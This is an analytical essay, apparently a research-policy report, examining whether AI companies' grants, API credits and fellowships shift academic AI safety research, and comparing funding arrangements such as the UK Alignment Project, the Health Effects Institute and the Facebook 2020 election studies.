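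Mentoring is probably the programs' most direct influence on what academics study. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* describes contacts outside a project, such as conferences and cooperation between laboratories, as a constant influence on scientists' decisions. In Anthropic's fellowship, mentors pitch the project ideas. Close contact with companies seems fairly rare among ordinary academics, though. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examined AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, found less collaboration between academics and industry than expected, and raised the possibility that the two groups' topics would diverge. Co-authorship is an imperfect measure of contact, however, because a conversation in OpenAI's shared Slack workspace would not show up in it.

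Jobs may have a larger effect than grants. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) suggests that both graduates and established researchers may move toward topics that improve their chances of being hired by a company. According to earlier research that Gnewuch cites, a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry. Hiring could steer academic work a great deal even without the grant programs, since a student who hopes to work at Anthropic might take up interpretability whether or not Anthropic gave away credits.

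Reluctance to criticize is the hardest to detect, because nobody can count papers that researchers decided not to write. Bo and colleagues interviewed a policy manager at a nonprofit who distrusted companies' evidence about their own models and so funded student fellowships at universities, which the manager considered more neutral. That is sensible as long as company money doesn't make universities less neutral too. One partial test would be to check whether grantees who evaluate several companies' models judge their funder's models less harshly than other evaluators do.

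### What studies of industry funding have found

Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of every tenure-track research professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to see who had received money from large technology companies. Of the 267 professors, 77 had, 72 apparently had not, and 118 didn't publish enough information to tell. The headline figure of 52 percent leaves out those 118. The true share could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of them had company funding, to 73 percent, if all of them did.

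Among professors who had written at least one paper on AI ethics, 19 of the 33 with known funding, or 58 percent, had received company grants or awards. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted jobs and support during graduate study, the figure rose to 32 of 33. They concluded that companies could influence what these professors worked on. But 48 of the 83 AI researchers with known funding, also 58 percent, had company grants, so professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have them than AI researchers in general. The survey also didn't record whether the money came before or after a professor took up a topic, and it covered four elite universities in 2020, years before the fast grants.

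Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, measured dependence on companies' products rather than on their money. They read 100 of the 829 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing, and recorded which models, datasets and earlier results each paper relied on most. Of these papers, 87 used a pretrained model, and companies had produced nearly all of those models. In 2022, 13 percent of papers in the field's main archive had industry authors, but company work made up more than three times that share of the work that the sampled papers relied on most.

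That comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance, because 44 of the 100 sampled papers had at least one company author. The excess would look much smaller against that benchmark. The papers also predate the fast grants, and academics could download many of the models they used, which gives a company much less control than a paid API does. Aitken and colleagues say they haven't proved capture, which would require showing that researchers would have asked different questions without the reliance on industry.

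Gnewuch came closer to measuring grants by looking at which funders authors thanked in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 4,801 of the papers, or about 10 percent. The share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Company-funded papers cited a slightly narrower range of fields: 77 percent of their citations went to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75 percent for papers with public or nonprofit money and 72 percent for papers with no funding.

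A difference of two percentage points is weak evidence that companies narrow research. Company-funded papers also had only a small tendency to cite one another, and the tendency was stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones. The data end in 2022, before the fast grants and the AI Safety Fund existed. They also depend on acknowledgments, so a researcher who forgot to mention a gift of credits would count as unfunded.

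Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. They used OpenAI's models to help identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. By the end of the period, only academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias. About 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies' dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation. On misinformation, the universities produced 53 papers and the companies eight, after adjusting for shared authorship.

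The gap on ethics and bias remained in March 2025, though it should have closed if developers had fully shifted these universities' work toward their own priorities. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) also describes a division of labor, with universities working more on efficiency, robustness and theory, and companies more on large-scale deployment. But these are broad averages, which would barely change even if every grant had completely redirected a lab. Three of the six universities, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Berkeley, received $2.4 million in fast grants between them and wrote more than 2,100 of the generative AI papers. Many of the funded projects had also had only about a year to produce a paper.

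The best attempt to link company ties to research topics comes from the study of social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, looking for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them, or written papers with their staff. The study found such ties in 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent of the 295 disclosed one.

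Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five clusters by the earlier work they cited. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred studies of users to studies of their own products, but it doesn't show that any researchers changed topics. Meta may simply fund psychologists who already run experiments on false headlines because their work is more useful to it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't definitively show that industry money redirects attention.

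When they checked the CVs of academics who edited these papers, they also found that public sources revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded those academics. A similar study of AI safety that relied on acknowledgments could miss most of the funding from developers' programs.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even if academic work on oversight and dangerous capabilities grew after 2023, and grant winners did a lot of it, there would be several explanations that don't involve the programs steering researchers.

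The most obvious alternative explanation is that funders picked researchers who were already working on developers' priorities, rather than steering them toward those priorities. Research described in Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* found that few scientists leave their original focus, that those who do move gradually, and that their new interests usually include favorite topics from earlier in their careers. Donors can also seek out particular researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report in The Intercept that Eric Schmidt, who helped pay for the fast grants, had received advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should fund.

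A second possibility is that safety researchers changed topics as part of a wider shift. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers in many fields turned to language models without any encouragement from a grant program. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) compares software engineering papers from 2018 to 2022 with those from 2023 to 2025. It reports each topic's share of AI papers as well as the totals, because in a growing field a topic can gain papers while its share shrinks. Although it covers every paper from the selected conferences and journals, it does not conclude that AI research displaced other work, because that would require knowing what researchers submitted and what reviewers rejected. Studies of published safety research have the same limitation.

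The influence of philanthropists with similar aims is harder to separate from that of the companies. A professor with grants from both Open Philanthropy and OpenAI may have changed research direction because of either grant, or neither. Donors' loyalties can also be unclear. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which contributed to the AI Safety Fund, also supported the critique of corporate research by Strauss and colleagues.

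Finally, some of the developers' priorities came from universities. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' focus partly on a philosophy of existential risk, which they say spread through corporate research and eventually into academia. Yet the people they associate with it include Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. When OpenAI pays a Berkeley lab to work on controlling superhuman AI, it is at least partly funding an idea that academics helped develop. Weak-to-strong generalization is a better test of the companies' own influence, because OpenAI seems to have introduced it.

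These explanations make different predictions. If selection is the full explanation, winners' topics should look much the same before and after the award. If ChatGPT was responsible, rejected applicants and people who never applied should have changed topics just as much as the winners. If philanthropy started the shift, the shift should be visible before late 2023 among people philanthropists had funded.

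### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists study. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites proposals on particular topics, and Myers examined which scientists responded and how close each topic was to their earlier work. His model also accounted for competition, because scientists who expect many strong rivals may not apply.

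A scientist's similarity to a funding call mattered far more than the money offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the main estimate from Myers's working paper: moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a difference Myers called qualitatively small, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), gives no dollar figure in its abstract but still describes the costs of switching as large.

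The developers' programs were tiny by that standard. Under Myers's estimate, shifting one scientist's research a short distance would take about $1 million a year. The fast grants averaged about $200,000, a fifth of that amount, and the whole $10 million pool would have shifted ten scientists for a year. An average second-round award from the AI Safety Fund would cover less than half a scientist-year, and $1,000 of API credits would cover a thousandth.

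The low odds of winning weakened the incentive further. Applicants had to decide whether to change their plans before they knew if they would get the money. With 50 awards for 2,700 proposals, an average grant had an expected value of about $3,700 for a typical applicant. Few professors would abandon a research program for that. The large number of proposals suggests that many applicants were already interested in the subject or found the short application easy to write.

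Biomedical research is a poor guide to how easily AI researchers can change topics. A biologist who changes topics may need new equipment, animals and years of training, while an AI researcher can sometimes switch from image models to language models in a few months. Switching is probably easiest for students, who have spent little time on any topic. OpenAI's fellowship paid for a student's whole year, so it could plausibly have determined what some students worked on. A small lab with no other way to pay for experiments might also adjust its research for a modest award.

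Other research suggests that funding can encourage researchers to pursue new directions when it gives them freedom. *Off the beaten path* cites a 2011 study by Azoulay and colleagues, who found that a Howard Hughes Medical Institute program encouraged biomedical scientists to explore new lines of investigation. It also cites evidence that scientists with tenure diversify more, perhaps because they won't lose their jobs if a project fails. The developers' grants were mostly shorter and tied to a project, so they gave researchers less freedom to explore.

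The programs may have influenced the kind of project more than its subject. In a national survey, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked academics how hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length would change their plans. Longer grants made only tenured academics more willing to take risks. Longer grants and larger grants each made academics less concerned with speed. The AI Safety Fund's one-year limit would therefore tend to favor quick, low-risk projects, though academics might respond differently to real grants.

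Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which might more than offset the extra cost of directing research. If the same happened with the fast grants, OpenAI could have got good alignment research for its money while drawing very few researchers away from other topics.

### A study that could settle it

The best available test would compare winners with applicants who only just missed out. A top-ranked proposal and a hopeless one probably come from very different researchers, but the proposals ranked 45th and 55th out of 2,700 are likely to be about equally good. If 50 win, the difference between those two is largely luck. The study would have four steps:

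1. Get the full list of applicants, their proposals and the reviewers' scores from the funder.
2. Select those just above and just below the line for funding.
3. Sort all their papers from three years before and three years after the decision by topic, using readers who don't know who won.
4. Compare how much each group changed.

Economists call the last step a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose the readers count the share of each lab's papers that deal with the developers' priorities, and find the following (the numbers are invented):

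| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Narrowly rejected applicants | 22% | 37% | 15 points |

estimated effect = (45 − 20) − (37 − 22) = 25 − 15 = 10 percentage points

The share rose by 25 points among the winners. It also rose by 15 points among the rejected applicants, perhaps because of ChatGPT, so the estimated effect of the grants is the remaining 10 points. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the grants. Researchers can partly check that by comparing the groups in earlier years. If the share was already rising faster among the winners before the award, the estimate is too high.

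Even with all the data, a study might miss a small effect. If the changes across labs have a standard deviation of 30 points, a comparison of 50 winners with 50 near-misses has a margin of error of about 12 points. An estimated effect of 10 points could reflect a true effect anywhere from −2 to 22. The AI Safety Fund's 11 awards would be far too few. OpenAI's credit program might have enough recipients, but $1,000 in credits probably has such a small effect that even a large study could miss it.

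Shares can also mislead because they can rise without any decline in other work. A lab might publish ten papers before its grant, two of them on oversight, and 15 afterward, seven of them on oversight. Its oversight share would rise from 20 to 47 percent, but it would still publish eight papers on other subjects, so the grant would have added work without displacing any. To show that grants displaced fairness research, critics would need evidence that the number of fairness papers fell, and fell more among grant winners than among applicants who narrowly missed out.

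More fundamentally, the comparison can't detect the effect of the call itself, because both groups read it and wrote a proposal. If the call persuaded hundreds of people to start working on superhuman AI, winners and losers would have shifted toward the topic equally, and the estimated effect would be zero. Measuring that shift would require another comparison group of similar researchers who never applied. Rejected applicants may also find money elsewhere and do the project anyway, which would make the grant look less important than it was.

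OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum could make such a study possible by giving their records to an outside team that promised not to identify anyone. In future programs, they could also choose by lottery among proposals that reviewers rate about equally. Without their help, researchers could compare periods or subfields in which companies were very active with others in which they weren't, as Aitken and colleagues suggest. But this would be much less convincing, because companies tend to be active in subfields that are growing for other reasons.

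### Three traceable cases

Outsiders can currently examine only a few awardees, and this sample is biased because it includes only people who published something or whose university advertised the grant.

Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora won a joint fast grant to study the theory of weak-to-strong generalization. Whether this changed their research topic depends on how broadly the topic is defined. Weak-to-strong generalization was probably new to them, since OpenAI had only just introduced the idea. But both were already deep learning theorists who had written papers together, and the project was still about the theory of how neural networks learn. They might also have taken up such an interesting new problem without the money.

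Buyl and colleagues, who compared how people and models apply conflicting principles, thanked OpenAI for GPT-4o credits that "enabled our experiments". They also acknowledged the Flemish government, the European Research Council, two National Science Foundation grants and an Apple fellowship for one author. One of the foundation's grants appears to come from its program on fairness in AI, which Amazon co-sponsored. A critic could cite that grant to argue that OpenAI's credits helped turn fairness researchers toward alignment, although the question of who decides which principle takes priority is close to fairness research, and the team may have chosen it before asking for credits. The paper doesn't seem to have treated OpenAI leniently, and it also tested other companies' models.

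The third case is *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), an MIT study of half a million papers that examines how scientists use large AI models. Microsoft, Open Philanthropy and the Sloan Foundation funded it, and OpenAI provided research credits. The claim in its title would suit a company that wants scientists to use newer models, but it may also be true. Even a complete record of the team's earlier papers couldn't show which of the four supporters, if any, influenced the choice of subject.

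## Which funding arrangements protect researchers' independence?

It could take years to find out how much the developers' programs have changed academic research. In the meantime, funders and universities can limit the ways a sponsor could influence it. A sponsor can set the topics, choose the recipients, control their access to what they study, or stop them from publishing.

The table shows who holds each of these powers in the developers' programs and in the Alignment Project, a British government fund that takes company money. It also includes two precedents from outside AI safety: a research institute that the US government and carmakers fund jointly, and studies of the 2020 US election that academics did with Facebook.

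| Arrangement | Who sets the topics? | Who picks the winners? | Who controls access? | Who can stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fast grants | OpenAI | OpenAI | Developers, except for open-weight models | Nobody, under the published terms |
| AI Safety Fund, since its change of manager in 2025 | The companies' association | The companies' association | Developers, except for open-weight models | Unclear |
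| OpenAI's API credits | Researchers, within OpenAI's priorities | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody, but OpenAI can suspend accounts |
| Alignment Project | A government institute, with outside advisers | Government-run panels, though funders may also score proposals | Developers, except for open-weight models | Depends on who funds the project |
| Health Effects Institute | Independent scientists | Independent scientists | No company, for most studies | Nobody, since the institute publishes all results |
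| Facebook election studies | Academics and Facebook together | Facebook chose two lead academics, who chose the others | Facebook | Facebook, on privacy or legal grounds |

### How the Alignment Project chose its winners

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with over £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and made 60 awards. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million.

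UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describe the selection process:

1. Applicants send a short outline. The institute's own researchers judge whether it is relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team can deliver it.
2. Shortlisted applicants spend about three weeks improving the proposal with one of those researchers, whom the institute calls a research sponsor.
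3. A separate panel assesses the full proposals. Research sponsors can't sit on it, in case they favor projects they helped to write.
4. A selection board decides which projects to fund.

The rule about research sponsors is sensible, but the institute's own staff had more influence over the result than the panel did. Staff shortlisted only 101 applicants, about one in eight, and the panel never saw the other 700 or so proposals. About three in five of the shortlisted applicants then won an award.

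### What influence the company funders keep

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund. It said it contributed because alignment needs independent teams whose ideas might still work if the leading labs' methods fail. It also said its money did not influence the selection process and only let the fund support more projects that had already been vetted.

Applicants couldn't have tailored their proposals to OpenAI, because they didn't know it would be a funder. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its contribution. Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, wrote in late November that about 100 applications were very promising but that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. OpenAI's contribution covered between a third and just over two-fifths of that gap.

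Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were involved from the start, however, and the application guidance allowed each funder to "review and score" proposals by its own criteria. This scoring is the companies' clearest route to influence. The institute doesn't explain how much the scores counted, and it is unclear whether either company submitted any. A low score from one company is presumably weaker than a veto, because another funder could still pay for the project.

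Companies also have some indirect influence over the topics. UK AISI writes the research agenda and accepts ideas from outside it, but in *Our priority research areas* it suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit. The seven advisers who guide the project include a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

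Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 awards. UK AISI says its advisers guide the research focus and do not choose winners. It also promised applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account, but it is unclear how UK AISI handled this one.

The institute needs the companies for its other work too. It advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and falling out with the developers that provide this access would be awkward.

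Even so, a company would not commission the projects the institute has described for its next product. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. Another project will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Neither project would have suited the AI Safety Fund, which prefers applied work on deployed models.

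But the government's involvement did not much broaden the range of research the fund would support. The fund is for research on reducing the risks from misaligned AI, so a study of whether developers keep their safety promises would have had trouble qualifying.

### The government's terms

Winners funded by the British government sign a standard agreement with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the institute. The other funders may use different terms.

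The agreement published by DSIT has a fairly generous intellectual property clause. Researchers own what they produce, and the department gets a free, irrevocable, worldwide license to use it in support of other projects. The license allows the department to publish the material, sell it or pass it on. The government could therefore give AI companies a new safeguard that a university had hoped to sell them.

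Researchers don't need the department's approval to publish a paper, and they can spend grant money on publishing their results. The confidentiality clause is less clear. Its definition of confidential information includes anything either side develops during the project, but researchers need consent only to disclose information "belonging to the Authority", meaning the department. Since researchers own their results, the clause probably doesn't stop them from publishing. An explicit right to publish would remove the doubt.

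UK AISI told applicants that it would settle any publication restrictions case by case for projects with other funders. It warned that projects with venture capital, which the fund offers to companies, might face limits on commercially sensitive information.

The department has much more control over the work itself. It can change the project's scope or budget with reasonable notice, but researchers can't change the project. It reviews progress every month and normally pays in arrears. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, which gives little security to a professor who has just hired a postdoc.

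The department can also stop payments or demand money back if any employee of the university "brings the Authority into disrepute". A professor who criticized the government's AI policy might reasonably worry about this, even if the department never used the clause that way. OpenAI's fast grants required very little of recipients. A government fund can therefore protect researchers from companies but still leave them less free day to day than a company grant would.

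These terms may have changed before anyone signed them, since the published version still contains a note from one official asking another whether part of the text needs changing.

### The missing second round

In February 2026, the British government announced that a second round would open that summer (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated, without giving a reason, that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants.

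The fund had also lost some of the people who ran it. Irving and other members of the institute's alignment team left to start Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. They chose not to join an AI company, partly because they might find that alignment is harder than the companies hope and "might need to yell" about it. They also thought safety research inside the companies had settled on too few approaches. But they acknowledged companies might not share their most advanced models with an independent group unless it invested heavily in security.

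It is unclear whether these departures caused the change of plan. Academics who had spent the spring preparing proposals had nowhere to submit them. OpenAI's fast grants and student fellowship don't seem to have had a second round either, so public funding was no more dependable in this case than a company's.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit that studies air pollution, keeps its sponsors further away from the research. In the late 1970s, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chief executives of car companies wanted science on vehicle emissions that both sides could trust, so they set up the institute in 1980. According to EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*, the agency provides half of the institute's core funding and 28 companies that make or sell vehicles or engines provide the other half, so neither side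 can take away all the money by leaving.

The two sides that sponsor the Health Effects Institute have to agree on its board, but they don't choose the scientists below it. The board appoints a research committee without the sponsors' approval, and this committee selects projects competitively. A separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes all of them, positive and negative, with the reviewers' commentary. The AI Safety Fund has no comparable separation, because company representatives sit on the board of the association that awards its grants.

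The institute is best known for commissioning an independent reanalysis of two American studies that linked fine-particle pollution to earlier deaths. Industry groups had attacked the studies when the government used them to justify stricter air-quality standards. The independent team reanalyzed the original data and, in 2000, largely confirmed the findings. Because carmakers had helped pay for the reanalysis, they could not easily dismiss the result as the work of activists.

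EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) also praises the institute's "impartial science" and reports that the agency granted it $25 million for 2015 to 2020. A sponsor's praise is weak evidence, since the EPA would be unlikely to admit that it had wasted the money.

The institute's main weakness, at least early on, was that it worked slowly. *Air Quality Standards*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that in 1986, after six years of existence, the institute had completed four projects and had 49 under way. The institute also plans its research in five-year periods, such as 2020 to 2025, according to EPA. An AI version would have to work much faster, since six years is longer than the time between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

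The structure can at least be copied. HEI Energy, an HEI affiliate that studies the health effects of oil and gas production, has the same kind of committees. Its research committee writes the calls for proposals and chooses the studies. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton alongside the EPA and a private foundation.

This arrangement would be harder to copy in AI for two reasons. First, carmakers faced emissions rules whatever they did, so they had good reason to want trustworthy evidence, while AI developers face far fewer rules that depend on outside research. Second, air pollution researchers can usually get what they need without a carmaker's help, by buying a car, running its engine and measuring the exhaust. AI researchers can't buy a copy of GPT-6, so they depend on its developer for access.

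### The Facebook election studies

In the 2020 Facebook studies, the company, now called Meta, controlled the data but gave up most of its control over the papers. It invited two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to lead the work, and they recruited 15 others. The academics took no money from the company, registered their plans before seeing the data, and had the final word on what the papers said. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds.

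These protections were strong, and they made possible experiments that no outsider could have run alone. In one, the researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. After three months, this had changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on their political polarization. The result was useful, but the first papers did not come out until July 2023, nearly three years after the election.

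The project also had an appointed observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not consider the project a model for future collaborations. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew what the company had recorded, but the academics could not ask for data they didn't know existed. Their independence depended on Meta's permission, which the company could refuse next time.

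In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its ordinary feed around the election to reduce misinformation. The experiment had compared the time-ordered feed with this altered version, so its results may not apply to the algorithm in normal use. Meta replied that it had announced the changes at the time. Academics who test a hosted AI model also risk getting results that don't apply to the model in normal use.

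The project still worked better than Social Science One, Facebook's earlier and much-delayed data-sharing scheme. AI developers could adopt the project's publication rule immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic currently reserve the right to remove confidential material from embedded evaluators' reports, which is much broader than a right to object on privacy or legal grounds.

### Rules that universities could adopt

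Reuben Kirkham of Monash University makes some of the most detailed proposals for universities in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*. Kirkham accepts that companies may fund a field, as long as they can't reward particular academics for being friendly to them.

**Independent reviewers.** Kirkham wants reviewers with no ties to the sponsor to judge proposals without knowing who wrote them. The main objection is delay. The Alignment Project took more than five months from its application deadline to announce its awards, much longer than OpenAI planned for its fast grants. But the AI Safety Fund took even longer, although the companies' own association was running it by the end, so independence is not the only cause of slow decisions.

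Anonymity is harder to achieve because reviewers in a small field can often guess who wrote a proposal, and they can't assess a team's record without knowing who is on it. Independent reviewers seem more important than anonymous applicants. Companies might give less if they can't choose the winners, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all contributed to a fund where a government institute runs the selection process.

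**A levy on industry grants.** Universities could take a large share of each company grant and spend it on research that companies are unlikely to support. With a 30 percent levy, a $200,000 grant for work on scalable oversight would provide $60,000 that could fund a historian of the AI industry. This addresses the worry that company money shifts a whole department's research toward the topics companies favor.

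One objection to a levy is that companies would take their money elsewhere. OpenAI capped overhead on its fast grants at 10 percent, so a university with a 30 percent levy would have had to negotiate an exception or turn the money down. Companies could also fund nonprofits, which already win most of the AI Safety Fund's grants. A levy would therefore work only if many leading universities adopted it together. It would also be hard to apply to API credits, because OpenAI ties them to one account and the historian has little use for them. Even if the levy succeeded, the historian's job would depend on the department continuing to attract company money.

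Universities could stop counting industry grants toward promotion. This is the cheapest proposal because it requires no new money. Professors could still apply to OpenAI for grants, but they wouldn't have to do so for the sake of promotion.

Young academics with few other sources of funding are the most likely to lose out. Someone who has just spent months winning a company grant would get no credit for it, at a time when public grants are hard to win. A fair version would ignore the money but still count the research. Kirkham would go further and give papers that large companies supported less than full weight in promotions. That seems a mistake, because a paper that used OpenAI's credits to expose a serious flaw in GPT-6 would count for less than a dull paper written without company support.

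### Public computing and a legal right of access

Governments could reduce academics' dependence on companies by providing public computing power. The US National Science Foundation has piloted a national AI research resource since 2024, and Britain opened a large AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, in Bristol in 2025. With enough public computing power, a university lab could run even the largest open-weight models without a company's help.

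The main objection to public computing is its cost, since governments would have to keep buying new chips to keep it useful. They may be tempted to let companies pay. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA all contributed to the American pilot, and Amazon Web Services supplies computing for the Alignment Project. Corporate donations are less worrying than a company choosing projects, but a public resource that relies on them can shrink when the donors lose interest. Public computers also can't run a closed model unless its developer provides it.

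Letting someone other than the developer decide which researchers get access would take either the developer's agreement or a law. The European Union already has such a law for online platforms, the Digital Services Act. It lets researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern serious risks to society that the law covers, such as harm to elections or public health. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets, and if it does, it must suggest another way to meet the request.

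A similar law for AI could let an approved academic read a closed model's output probabilities or test a version without safety training. The weights could stay on the developer's computers. The regulator would decide who got access, so a developer couldn't reserve it for researchers it liked. Such a law would go much further than a safe harbor, which protects researchers who already have access but doesn't entitle anyone to more.

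Developers' strongest objection would be security. Leaking a leading model without safeguards could be more dangerous than leaking a list of accounts, because the model could help someone plan an attack. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring researchers to work in secure facilities, though this would favor rich universities. Regulators would also need enough expertise to tell when a company's security objection was an excuse. Companies may also resist giving researchers access even when the law requires it. In December 2025, the EU fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

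Kirkham also proposes that conferences and journals refuse papers based on company resources that other qualified researchers had no fair chance to use. This wouldn't need a new law, and it would pressure developers because their own scientists want to publish too. But it would have kept the Facebook experiments out of the journals, and for now it would exclude much of the best evidence about unreleased AI models.

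A right of access could also be too slow. The detailed EU rules for platform data took effect only in October 2025, three years after the law was adopted. If a regulator took six months to approve an academic's application, the model the academic had asked to study might no longer be available. A law for AI would therefore have to set short deadlines and require developers to keep old versions running for researchers.
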